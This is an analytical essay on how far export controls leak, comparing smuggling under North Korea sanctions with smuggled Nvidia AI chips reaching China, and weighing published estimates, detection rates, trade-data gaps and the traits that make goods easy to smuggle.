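Suppose a country would buy 1,000 machine tools a year without export controls. The controls allow it 100, and smugglers bring in another 150. The leakage ratio is 15%, and the country gets a quarter of what it wanted, but 60% of the machines it gets are smuggled. If the government enforcing the controls then cuts the allowance to zero and smugglers increase their deliveries to 170, all of the country's machines are smuggled, but it gets 80 fewer than before. The smuggled share can therefore rise even as the controls become more effective.

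Nobody can observe what the target would have bought without the controls, so analysts use another baseline, usually the legal limit, the quantity before the controls, or the target's current stock. The same flow can look very large against one of these and small against another.

### Refined oil

Resolution 2397 allows the DPRK 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year. In 2023, 55 countries told the Security Council's sanctions committee that tankers had made 87 deliveries between January and mid-September, bringing up to 1.5 million barrels. Russia and China disputed the method. Observers can see a tanker arrive but have to estimate its cargo, which is why the figure is given as "up to" 1.5 million. Even if the tankers had carried only a third of that amount, they would have used up the year's allowance by mid-September.

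NK News' *North Korea may have exceeded its yearly fuel cap* describes an earlier complaint of this kind, which 43 countries attached to a 2020 Panel of Experts report. The Panel alleged that 56 fuel shipments had arrived from January through May, and that the DPRK might have exceeded its yearly limit within the first month.

Since Russia ended the Panel's work, eleven states have continued it through the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Their report *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) compares official and observed oil deliveries for 2024. Two countries reported to the UN deliveries of about 300,000 barrels, or 60% of the yearly cap. Researchers at the Open Source Centre and the BBC used satellite images to count 43 visits by North Korean tankers to one oil terminal in Russia's Far East between March and October, and estimated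 that the ships had collected more than a million barrels. AOG Digital's *Russia Shipping Oil to North Korea Above UN Mandated Levels* cites an American official who told Reuters that Russia had shipped over 165,000 barrels in March 2024 alone, about a third of the yearly cap.

The official total for North Korea's oil imports in 2025 was 96.6% of the UN cap. South Korea's National Intelligence Service puts the real quantity at more than seven times the cap, according to *North Korea Exceeds UN Oil Import Cap by Seven Times*, a June 2026 article from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. This estimate calls for some caution, because the agency gave it to a lawmaker who was using it to criticise his government's sanctions policy, and the press accounts do not explain how the agency reached it. But the official total is certainly too low, because Russia stopped reporting its deliveries to the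 UN more than two years earlier.

Seven times the cap is about 3.5 million barrels. In 2017, shortly before the cap, the United States estimated that the DPRK was importing nearly 4.5 million barrels of refined oil a year, so its 2025 imports were close to 80% of the old level. Dividing the three million barrels above the cap by the 2017 baseline gives a leakage ratio of about two-thirds. The 2023 estimate implies a yearly pace of 2.1 million barrels, 1.6 million of them above the cap, for a ratio of just over a third. If both estimates are roughly right, the ratio nearly doubled in two years while the wording of the sanctions stayed the same. The main change in those years was Russia's willingness to supply oil.

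Fuel prices can be used to check for leakage without counting tankers, because they should rise if fuel becomes scarce. In a research brief published by the Cato Institute (2021), the economist Kyoochul Kim, who had studied North Korean oil prices, concluded that the DPRK might be obtaining about as much refined oil as before the sanctions. Kim did not think this made the sanctions useless. The regime depends on fuel for its stability, so it goes to more trouble to smuggle oil than other goods, and the sanctions probably leak more on oil than on anything else.

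### Coal, total trade and arms

The UN has banned all North Korean coal exports since August 2017, so any coal that leaves is leakage. Because the legal limit is zero, leakage is compared here with trade before the ban. According to Chinese customs figures, China bought about 22 million tonnes in 2016. South Korean intelligence estimates that North Korea still shipped about 1.5 million tonnes in 2025, often with papers that gave Russia as the origin. That is roughly 7% of what China bought in 2016.

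The Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a group in Seoul, considers the South Korean estimate a "bare minimum". AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that the Alliance and the British research group Data Desk counted large ships in satellite images of five North Korean ports. The count rose from 783 in 2019 to 3,756 in 2025, with most of the increase at Nampo, the main coal port. The two groups also found that sanctioned vessels had docked at foreign ports up to 25 times in 2025, compared with four times in 2019. The Alliance points out that one bulk carrier holds about 39,000 tonnes, so fewer than 40 voyages a year would account for the whole estimate.

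The ship counts are good evidence that traffic has grown, but they cannot be converted into tonnes of coal. They include every cargo ship large enough to carry goods such as iron or weapons, and they would also rise if ships waited longer in port or if satellites photographed the ports more often. Even if the South Korean estimate were tripled, coal exports would be about a fifth of their 2016 level.

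Total trade fell even more steeply. Recorded exports dropped from $2.9 billion in 2016 to $260 million in 2019. The Korea Economic Institute's *The Impacts of Economic Sanctions and COVID-19 on the North Korean Economy* estimates that sanctions reduced exports by $8.71 billion and imports by $3.94 billion between 2017 and 2020. The pandemic, during which the DPRK closed its own borders, cut imports by another $2 billion in 2020 alone, so figures from that year onwards are a poor measure of the sanctions' effect unless an analyst separates the two causes. The National Committee on North Korea's *China-DPRK Trade* warns that estimates of this trade capture orders of magnitude and broad trends and should not be treated as precise. The fall in exports, about nine-tenths, is large enough to be clear even from imprecise estimates.

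Smuggling made up for only a small part of the loss at first. The 2016 cap on coal implied a price of about $53 a tonne, so 1.5 million tonnes of smuggled coal would earn about $80 million. Even twice that would be small compared with the $2.2 billion a year in lost exports. In *North Korea's Sanctions Evasion and Its Economic Implications*, written for a South Korean research institute, Kim (2021) looked at coal smuggling, the sale of fishing rights, cyber theft and illegal oil imports, and judged that together they did not cancel out the effect of the sanctions.

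That judgement is out of date, because the DPRK now earns money by supplying Russia with arms and soldiers. UNITED24 Media cites estimates by a research institute linked to South Korean intelligence that military cooperation with Russia may have earned the country as much as $14 billion, and that its economy grew by 3.7% in 2025, the fastest since the sanctions tightened. If the top of that estimate is right, the DPRK has earned more from arms and soldiers than sanctions cost it in exports between 2017 and 2020. An analyst who tracked coal alone would have recorded a leakage ratio of 7% and missed this. The target of any control meant to cut off money or computing power can likewise replace the lost supply with something the analyst is not measuring.

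### What the 2017 sanctions cost, and what they did not stop

Trade statistics depend on the honesty of the countries that report them. In *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the economic damage from sanctions mostly without these statistics. They took a list of North Korean companies that two state newspapers had mentioned since 2000, with each company's industry and location, and used it to estimate which industries each of 174 counties relied on. They combined these estimates with the UN's list of banned products to score each county's exposure to the sanctions. They then compared satellite measurements of light at night in 2013 and 2019, reasoning that factories working night shifts produce much of the light visible at 1:30 a.m.

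Counties that depended more on banned exports grew darker, with about 3% less light for each additional ten percentage points of exposure. Using the relation between light and output in similar Chinese counties, the researchers estimated that a county at the 75th percentile of exposure lost about 4% of its manufacturing output compared with one at the 25th. This estimate already accounts for successful evasion, because a factory that sells to smugglers still has its lights on. The effect of the bans on imported parts and machinery was less clear, because the counties that relied on them had been growing unusually fast before the sanctions.

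The team also bought price data for more than 70 products that contacts inside the country had collected from markets in six cities. Goods under import sanctions rose in price by 38% on average. The researchers found no such rise in Pyongyang, where the elite lives, and they suspect that the government moved scarce goods to the capital. Finally, they fitted a model of the whole economy to these findings, which gave an estimated fall of 12.9% in manufacturing output. The paper gives the fall in real income as 15.3% in its abstract and 15.9% in its introduction. The model depends on rough substitutes for data that the DPRK does not publish, such as using the number of newspaper mentions to estimate a company's size, but the results changed little in most of the alternative versions the researchers tried. When they allowed for government subsidies to industries short of imported parts, the fall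 in output shrank to 9.6%.

These are large losses by the standards of economic sanctions, but the weapons programmes still advanced. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counts more than 120 ballistic missile launches from 2006 to 2017 and about 150 from 2019 to April 2025, more than twice the annual rate. The missiles also improved. In 2023 the DPRK flew its first solid-fuel intercontinental missile, which crews can launch with less preparation than a liquid-fuelled one, and it followed with a larger model in 2024. It has released photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting uranium enrichment plants, and in 2022 he ordered an "exponential" increase in warhead production.

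The sanctions therefore reduced the supply of goods and raised costs across the economy, but did not deny the country the weapons capability that worried the Security Council. They may have delayed the weapons programmes. Nuclear tests stopped after 2017 and missile tests paused, but the DPRK had also begun talks with the United States and declared a moratorium, and nobody knows how quickly the programmes would have moved with open access to foreign goods. The findings on prices suggest one reason why national averages are a poor guide to the sanctions' effect on weapons. A government that shields its capital from shortages can shield its missile factories too, so the weapons programme may be the last part of the economy to run short.

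### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate for AI chips is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain outside China and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the flow at each end and combined the results. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, it used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input from a plausible range and records the spread of the answers.

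On the diversion side, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Epoch listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. It discounted cases in which some of the chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro it allowed anything from half to all of the $2.5 billion of servers, and for Megaspeed anything from none to all of 50,000 missing chips.
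3. It reduced the total again, typically by a fifth, for allegations that may be false or exaggerated.
4. It divided the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that anyone ever finds out about. Its middle value was 25%.

The estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. A rough hand calculation shows where this comes from. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the rest gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth leaves about 150,000, and dividing that by 25% gives about 600,000.

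On the resale side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times had found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch used a range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and a wider one for 2025. Sales per dealer were much less certain, with a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 dealers selling 2,000 chips each would account for 150,000 chips. Epoch then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. The resale-side estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

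The combined estimate, which gives more weight to diversion, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate is less secure than the agreement between the two sides suggests, because Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the documented total and no court has decided either case. The facts about Megaspeed are also in dispute. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of its 136,000 chips. It later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. If Nvidia is right, the documented total falls from 282,000 to about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch had included that possibility as one end of a range.

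The combined interval is also narrower than either of the original two, because Epoch averaged them as if their errors were unrelated. The errors may be related, since the same journalists supplied evidence for both estimates. Some of the servers the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may also be the ones prosecutors accuse the Supermicro defendants of diverting. An error in that reporting would push both estimates in the same direction.

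### A third, 3% or 15%

According to Epoch, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, and about 3% of the world's. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia calls chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That is a defensible description of a 3% share relative to Nvidia's worldwide business, but it is plainly wrong relative to the computing power Chinese developers have.

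The leakage ratio depends on how many chips China would have bought without controls, so neither share measures it. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and the other restricted countries had been providing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock, the whole stock is about 22 million. If China would have bought a fifth of that, or 4.4 million, the leakage ratio is roughly 15%, or between 7% and 36% across Epoch's interval. Including lawful imports and its own chips, China would have had a little over 40% of what it might otherwise have bought.

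This guess assumes that China would have kept its share while AI spending grew very fast, mostly at American companies. If its share had fallen to a tenth, the leakage ratio would be 30%. Chinese companies might also have bought fewer Chinese chips if they could have bought Nvidia's.

Even at the low end of Epoch's interval, smugglers delivered about 18 times as many H100s as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, although they spread them over two years and many buyers. The controls therefore could not have denied China as a whole the capability to train a model of that size. Even at the high end, smuggled chips were only about 7% of the world's computing power, so the controls did reduce the number of chips reaching China. How much Chinese AI companies depend on smugglers is less certain, because the smuggled share of China's computing power ranges from a fifth to more than half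 across the interval.

### Other estimates, and newer evidence

The first careful estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) models two routes, one through small shell companies and one through cloud firms that order in bulk and send part of the order on. The median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with stated stock that implied about 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several brokers may well have advertised the same servers.

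CNAS's median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 and 6% of its capacity for running finished models, far below Epoch's estimate of a third. Much of the difference arises because the estimates cover different periods. In 2024 Chinese companies could still legally buy large numbers of H20s, and the smuggled share rose after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025.

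*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extends the work to 2025 and stresses how uncertain the totals are. Epoch compared its own results with both. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
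| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch's total for the two years is about 25% higher than the others' in chips and almost 50% higher in H100-equivalents. The second gap is larger because Epoch believes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models. The estimates are not fully independent, so their similarity is weaker evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk based its 2025 projection on CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch modelled the resale part of its estimate closely on CNAS's work.

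Leakage's share of China's computing power in 2026 depends on lawful sales, most of which did not happen. One forecast gave licensed H200s about 60% of the computing power that China would acquire that year, Huawei's chips 25%, and smuggled chips, together with Huawei chips made illegally abroad, the remaining 15%. But by November only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China, according to Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate. He estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch left out remote use, most of which was lawful until the rule of November 2026 and so was not leakage. Under the new rule, some of the same rented capacity may need a licence, so measured leakage could rise even if no more chips are smuggled.

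Grunewald also cites a report in The Information in which two people who know a Megaspeed executive allege that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than the total in Epoch's list of documented cases. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and it is unclear how many of these chips are already on the list. If even half of them were smuggled and are not on the list, Epoch's median is probably too low.

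Customs records can be used to estimate smuggling without waiting for a court case. Each shipment should appear twice, as one country's export and another's import, and a smuggler who lies to the exporting country may have no reason to lie to Chinese customs. Juniewicz compared the two sets of records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, a $3 billion gap would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone, or a quarter of Epoch's median estimate.

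In *No Red Flags*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) extend the method to Taiwan. They found that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Part of the gap is harmless, because China lists goods by the country that made them and Taiwan by the country it ships them to. A Taiwanese server that travels lawfully through Malaysia would therefore add to the gap. The customs category also covers ordinary servers, so the researchers looked at the average price of servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia. It was $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs.

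They put the value visible in trade statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026, although not all of it went directly to China. Partly from private data, they estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in the country. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so that would be about a million H100s, and more in H100-equivalents if many of the chips are newer. This is above Epoch's median but within its interval, and it covers almost another year of smuggling. They are wrong to call their public data "infallible", since any trade statistic can contain errors, but the average price is hard to explain without a large number of AI servers.

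### The share that nobody detects

All estimates built from known cases depend on an assumed detection rate. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips and believe they find 10% of the total, the estimated total is 1,000,000. At 25% it is 400,000, and at 80% it is 125,000.

Epoch's 90% interval for the detection rate is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote, with a middle value of about 25% in both. The discrepancy has a fairly small effect, because 100,000 detected chips would imply a total of 125,000 at a rate of 80% and about 167,000 at 60%. Uncertainty at the low end matters far more. At a rate of 5%, which Epoch treats as very unlikely, the total would be two million.

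Epoch took the middle value from studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25% of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. It argues that chip smugglers resemble fraudsters more than drug traffickers, because they deceive a seller who keeps records, and that one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. But a tax authority can demand documents from everyone it suspects, while American investigators often cannot do that in Malaysia and never can in China, which is a reason to think the true rate is lower. The newest cases are also the least likely to have become public, since a long time passed between the US government's hold on shipments to Supermicro's buyer and the indictment.

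Goods are caught in transit much less often than they are discovered later. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia stopped $12.2 million of AI servers that the shipper had declared as electrical components. That is equal to about 0.1% of the $11 billion that SemiAnalysis found in the trade statistics for 2026.

The evidence on the DPRK has the same weakness. The Panel of Experts reported what satellite images, member states and journalists had revealed, and some kinds of evasion are much easier to detect than others. Anyone with satellite images can count tankers at an oil terminal, but a carton of electronic parts in a lorry from Dandong leaves no such trace. The oil estimates are therefore probably much closer to the truth than any count of smuggled components. Official trade records are even less reliable, since the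 countries reporting the trade were also the ones conducting it. Kim and colleagues show that reported trade in sanctioned goods fell to almost nothing after 2018, while the Panel found the oil cap broken every time over the same years.

Known cases are also an unreliable guide to trends. If the number of chip prosecutions doubles in a year, smuggling may have doubled, or prosecutors may have put twice as much effort into finding it. The end of the Panel in 2024 could reduce the number of published DPRK cases without any drop in smuggling. The cases that investigators find also differ from the ones they miss. Chip cases come to light most often when the suspects live in the United States, buy from an American company or talk to reporters, so a network that avoids all three will rarely appear in the data. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) reduced this problem by searching Southeast Asian trade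 and company data, as well as Chinese government records, which show restricted Nvidia chips reaching Chinese universities.

Statisticians can estimate a hidden total from two incomplete lists if different people compiled them independently. Suppose prosecutors know of 30 smuggled shipments and journalists know of 40, with 12 on both lists. The journalists found 40% of the shipments that prosecutors know of. If their 40 shipments are also 40% of all smuggled shipments, the total is 100. This method doesn't work for chips at present because prosecutors read the news and reporters read indictments. Their lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low.

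A random audit would measure leakage better. If inspectors chose 500 servers at random from all those exported to Malaysia and could not find 50 of them, about 10% of the exported servers would probably be missing, however skilled the smugglers were. Nvidia's search for Megaspeed's chips was not random, because it covered a single company that was already under suspicion. CNAS has proposed software that would let owners prove that their chips are not in China, which could show how many chips are unaccounted for, including those that no investigator has thought to look for.

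## Traits that make a good easy or hard to smuggle

Oil shipments are easier to track than electronic parts partly because of what the goods themselves are like. The sceptic's claim that AI chips are no harder to divert than the goods the DPRK obtained therefore depends on which traits make a good easy to smuggle, and on how AI chips compare. Eight traits matter most:

- Value per kilogram. When it is high, transport costs hardly matter and a smuggler can use aircraft or couriers.
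- Size. A small item can travel in a suitcase or in the middle of a mixed load.
- Number of units needed. A buyer who needs ten of something can wait for ten lucky shipments.
- Lawful trade. The more of a good that moves legally, the less any one order stands out.
- Serial numbers. If the maker marks every unit, an investigator who finds one can ask who bought it.
- Dependence on the maker. Some goods need repairs, spare parts or software updates, which the maker can refuse.
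- Obsolescence. Someone who buys goods that age quickly has to keep smuggling.
- Visibility of the final use. Outsiders can see a missile truck on parade, but not a steel plate inside a submarine.

### Coal, oil and steel

The DPRK sells coal abroad despite several traits that should make it hard to smuggle. At the price implied by the 2016 export cap, about $53 a tonne, coal is worth about five cents a kilogram. Moving enough of it to matter requires ships or trains, and satellites photograph the ports, though an image stops a cargo only if a port or navy acts on it. Other traits help smugglers. Coal has no serial number, the buyer needs nothing further from the mine, and ships lawfully carry more than a billion tonnes of it a year. False papers naming Russia as the origin can be enough to disguise it, and nothing is left to inspect once a power station has burned it.

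Refined oil is worth more, very roughly a dollar a kilogram, but it is still bulky. The 3.5 million barrels that South Korean intelligence estimates for 2025 would weigh about 450,000 tonnes and take about 60 transfers the size of the Yuk Tung's in 2018. The DPRK also burns the fuel and has to replace it, so observers get new chances to see deliveries every month, although counting the tankers did not stop them.

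Steel is less conspicuous, because a customs officer can't tell special steel from ordinary plate by looking at it and the lawful trade in steel is huge. But it is heavy for its value. Salisbury describes a commercial counsellor at the North Korean embassy in Moscow, O Yong Ho, who sought 3,000 tonnes of submarine steel, more than a whole Romeo-class submarine weighs. It was worth more than $10 million, or a little over $3 a kilogram. An order that size needs a large mill and a ship or a train, so somebody is likely to ask who the customer is.

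A good is much easier to smuggle when the buyer needs less of it. The Panel of Experts estimated that North Korea needs about ten tonnes of aluminium powder a year for its solid-fuel missiles. One lorry could carry a year's supply, and in 2019 and 2020 an agent in Shenyang, China, allegedly sent several tonnes at a time.

### Missile trucks

The eight-axle trucks that the DPRK paraded in 2012 were huge and easy to recognise. Hanham, in *North Korea's Procurement Network Strikes Again*, identifies them as the WS51200, made by Wanshan, a subsidiary of a Chinese state missile builder. The model is 20 metres long, with a rated total weight of 122 tonnes. In October 2010 the parent company announced a sale to an unnamed foreign customer for 30 million yuan, or about $4.7 million. Japanese officials later boarded a freighter, the Harmony Wish, and found documents recording the delivery of eight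 trucks in 2011. If the contract covered all eight, each cost about $590,000.

Chinese bloggers matched the trucks to Wanshan's product photographs within minutes of the parade broadcast. By then the last four had been in the DPRK for eight months. Hanham cites the analyst Mark Hibbs's account that China refused to accept a draft Panel report on the trucks' origin. The published version included a photograph of one truck but did not mention where it came from. China said that its companies had exported nothing the UN prohibited.

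The trucks were easy to recognise, which helped outsiders find the maker but did not help get the trucks back. Only trucks for the largest missiles are this recognisable. Shephard Media's *UN reports on North Korea challenges* describes a later parade at which ordinary trucks from Sinotruk, a common Chinese make, hauled submarine-launched missiles.

### The missile from Kharkiv

Electronic parts are at the opposite extreme from the trucks, and most of the evidence about them comes from wreckage. On 2 January 2024, a North Korean ballistic missile, probably a KN-23 or KN-24, struck the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) reports that investigators who examined the remains on 27 January and 1 February found more than 290 foreign electronic components of 50 models, mostly from the navigation system. The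 components carried the marks of 26 companies headquartered in China, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States. Three-quarters of the parts had American brands, 16% had European ones and 9% had Asian ones.

Half of the 290 parts had a readable date code, and more than three-quarters of those codes fell between 2021 and 2023. About 110 parts can therefore be shown to be recent, and the rest were older or undated. Salisbury's figure of more than 150 parts bought in two years is higher than this evidence supports. The newest codes show that the missile was assembled no earlier than March 2023, at most ten months before the attack.

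The study shows that, after 17 years of UN sanctions, the DPRK could obtain recent foreign electronics and quickly build them into a working weapon. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024) describes four missiles, including one from August 2024 with a mark indicating production that year. A study by NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, found parts from 2021 to 2023 in a missile shot down over the Poltava region in September 2024.

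The study does not show that the companies sold to the DPRK or knew where their parts would go. A brand on a chip identifies the designer, which often has its chips made in another country. One missile also does not show how many missiles the supply could support, what the parts cost the DPRK, or whether it could have used Chinese parts instead. An expert Salisbury interviewed thought Western goods were "not make or break" for the missile programme. The share of American-branded parts also varies from missile to missile. Across all the North Korean missiles that Conflict Armament Research had examined by April 2025, American companies' marks appeared on 48% of components.

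Some of the marks were false. Radio Free Asia's *Japanese firm says its part found on North Korean missile is fake* relays a report in the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun, whose journalist found a fist-sized bearing engraved with "JAPAN" and a company's name in the Kharkiv wreckage. The company compared photographs of the bearing with the real product and called it counterfeit. A Conflict Armament Research official told the newspaper that several other parts were also fake. In RNZ (2024), a NAKO researcher says one manufacturer proved that a cheap component in a North Korean missile was counterfeit, while others often did not reply to questions.

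Nobody has published the number of fakes, so the true share of American and European parts could be a little or a lot lower than the marks suggest. Counterfeiters can also print false dates, which would weaken the evidence that a part is recent. The DPRK still had to import the parts, whoever made them, since Conflict Armament Research has found no evidence that the country makes its own chips for weapons. Katsuhisa Furukawa, a former member of the Panel of Experts, thought that middlemen had quite possibly tricked the DPRK into buying fakes, which could make its missiles less accurate. That would be a modest benefit of the sanctions, because buyers find it harder to complain to a supplier when the purchase is illegal.

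### What the debris shows about control lists

A wider study of missile and drone wreckage, *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), concludes that traditional control lists are poorly suited to the parts found. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, published the study, and Conflict Armament Research wrote part of it. Investigators sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace components, and the manufacturers often replied that the part had needed no licence when it was sold. One European maker of a signal relay found in a North Korean missile said it could not control where its relays went, because they have many civilian uses, reach buyers through many distributors and carry no serial numbers, and because it cannot see later sales.

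Investigators can sometimes trace such parts without serial numbers. One European company's component, made in March 2021, went lawfully to a Hong Kong distributor that April and ended up in a North Korean missile. The distributor's records listed three Chinese wholesalers as the customers. One of them had taken part in trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009, and former North Korean leader Kim Jong Il had reportedly visited the company.

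The tracing also showed that hundreds of supply chains led back to a handful of large distributors, where pressure could be applied. These distributors usually know less than the maker about suspicious orders. Hayes therefore recommends controls based on end use instead of longer lists of goods. An exporter that had reason to suspect a prohibited use would need a licence for any item, listed or not. Hayes concedes that this would not affect parts made in countries that do not take part in the controls.

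The 39 governments that sanction Russia have tried another approach, a shared list of 50 customs categories at high risk of diversion. The list covers more than 90% of the components in the sampled weapons, but also an enormous amount of harmless trade. There are too many parts in circulation to realistically check each one. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, cites a US congressional commission's figure of nearly one trillion chips of all kinds sold worldwide each year, of which advanced AI processors are a small percentage.

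### AI servers on the same scale

Most smuggled AI chips travel inside servers. TechInsights' *NVIDIA HGX B300 Benchmarking for AI Infrastructure* describes a current example, a rack-mounted server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. It weighs roughly 150 kilograms. The Next Web (2026) reported an American price of about $550,000 in April. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that dealers in China were asking up to $3.4 million by late November. At those prices, a server is worth about $3,700 a kilogram in the United States and up to about $23,000 a kilogram in China.

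| Trait | Coal and oil | Missile electronics | Missile trucks | Special steel | AI servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value per kg | Coal $0.05; oil about $1 | Often over $1,000 | About $5 to $15 | About $3 | $3,700 (US) to $23,000 (China) |
| Size | Shiploads | A few grams | 20 metres long | Lorry loads to shiploads | About 150 kg |
| Units needed | Up to millions of tonnes a year | Hundreds per missile | Eight delivered | Tens to thousands of tonnes | Thousands for a frontier cluster |
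| Lawful trade | Vast | Vast | Tiny | Vast | Large, with few makers |
| Serial numbers | None | Usually none | Yes | None | Yes |
| Need for the maker | None | None | Spare parts | None | Repairs and updates |
| Obsolescence | None | Slow | Slow | None | A few years |
| Final use visible | No, only the shipping | Only in wreckage | Yes, on parade | No | Only at large sites |

AI servers are worth some 70,000 times as much per tonne as coal. A tonne of coal is worth about $53, while a tonne of AI servers, which is between six and seven machines, is worth about $3.7 million at the American price. If coal cost three times as much, the ratio would still be over 20,000. At $53 a tonne, the entire 25,000-tonne cargo of the Wise Honest was worth about as much as two and a half servers. Freight is a large part of the cost of smuggled coal, but a server smuggler can afford to fly the goods anywhere,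 and customs officers looking for $10 million of servers are looking for less than three tonnes of cargo.

Judged by value per kilogram, AI servers are far easier to smuggle than coal, steel or trucks. They are about as easy to smuggle as missile electronics, since a five-dollar part that weighs a gram is worth $5,000 a kilogram. The sceptic's second premise looks right on this measure.

Servers differ sharply from missile electronics on the other traits. Every server and every chip in it has a serial number, so the maker can match any unit an inspector finds to an order. This helps only if someone sees the machine and checks more than the label. The Supermicro defendants allegedly evaded checks by moving labels onto dummy servers, and chips that report their own location are one proposed remedy. Investigators could trace the DPRK's missile electronics because Russia fired the missiles at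 Ukraine and the wreckage was recovered there. A server in a Chinese data centre leaves no wreckage to examine, and China has no reason to let American inspectors in.

Outsiders occasionally discover the final use anyway, as when Tom's Hardware reported that banned B300 chips were in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Such discoveries come too late to stop the delivery, as did the bloggers' recognition of the Wanshan trucks.

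Dependence on the maker hinders smuggling less than one might expect. Nvidia told Gerut that it gives diverted systems no service or support, and called diversion "a recipe for failure". But GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead boards of banned chips and modify them by hand. A large buyer could also keep spare servers. Refusing support probably makes smuggled machines less reliable and more expensive to run, but it seems to deter few buyers.

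AI chips lose value quickly. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reported that a server with A100 chips, a model then five or six years old, cost up to $82,000 in China, compared with $1.1 million for a new B300 system. But the price of the A100 servers had roughly tripled since late 2025, so buyers still had uses for old chips, even though they are a poor way to compete at the frontier.

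### The quantity argument

The traits covered so far suggest that a smuggler can move a single AI server about as easily as a box of missile parts. The best argument for the chip controls is that the buyer needs many servers.

The Kharkiv missile contained about 290 identified foreign parts. If each weighed ten grams, a high estimate for electronics, the parts for 100 such missiles would weigh 290 kilograms, about as much as two AI servers. Many are cheap, standard products that an agent could collect from ordinary distributors over a year without placing an unusual order, and a seized shipment would be cheap to replace.

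The 16,000 H100s behind Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would fill 2,000 eight-chip servers weighing about 300 tonnes. A cluster of 100,000 B300 chips, closer to what leading developers now use, would need 12,500 servers, which would weigh about 1,900 tonnes and cost about $6.9 billion at the American price. The buyer would have to put them in one place, connect them with specialised networking equipment and replace the ones that fail. Even at the H100's 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site would draw 140 megawatts, enough to need its own substation. A smuggler can hide individual servers, but orders and buildings of this size are hard to hide from anyone looking for them.

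Large orders also give sellers more chances to refuse. In the Thai case, prosecutors allege that one defendant ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, and that 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. According to Gerut, one company's compliance checks stopped that purchase, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. A buyer who wanted five servers might not have faced the same checks.

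### Small shipments and small clusters

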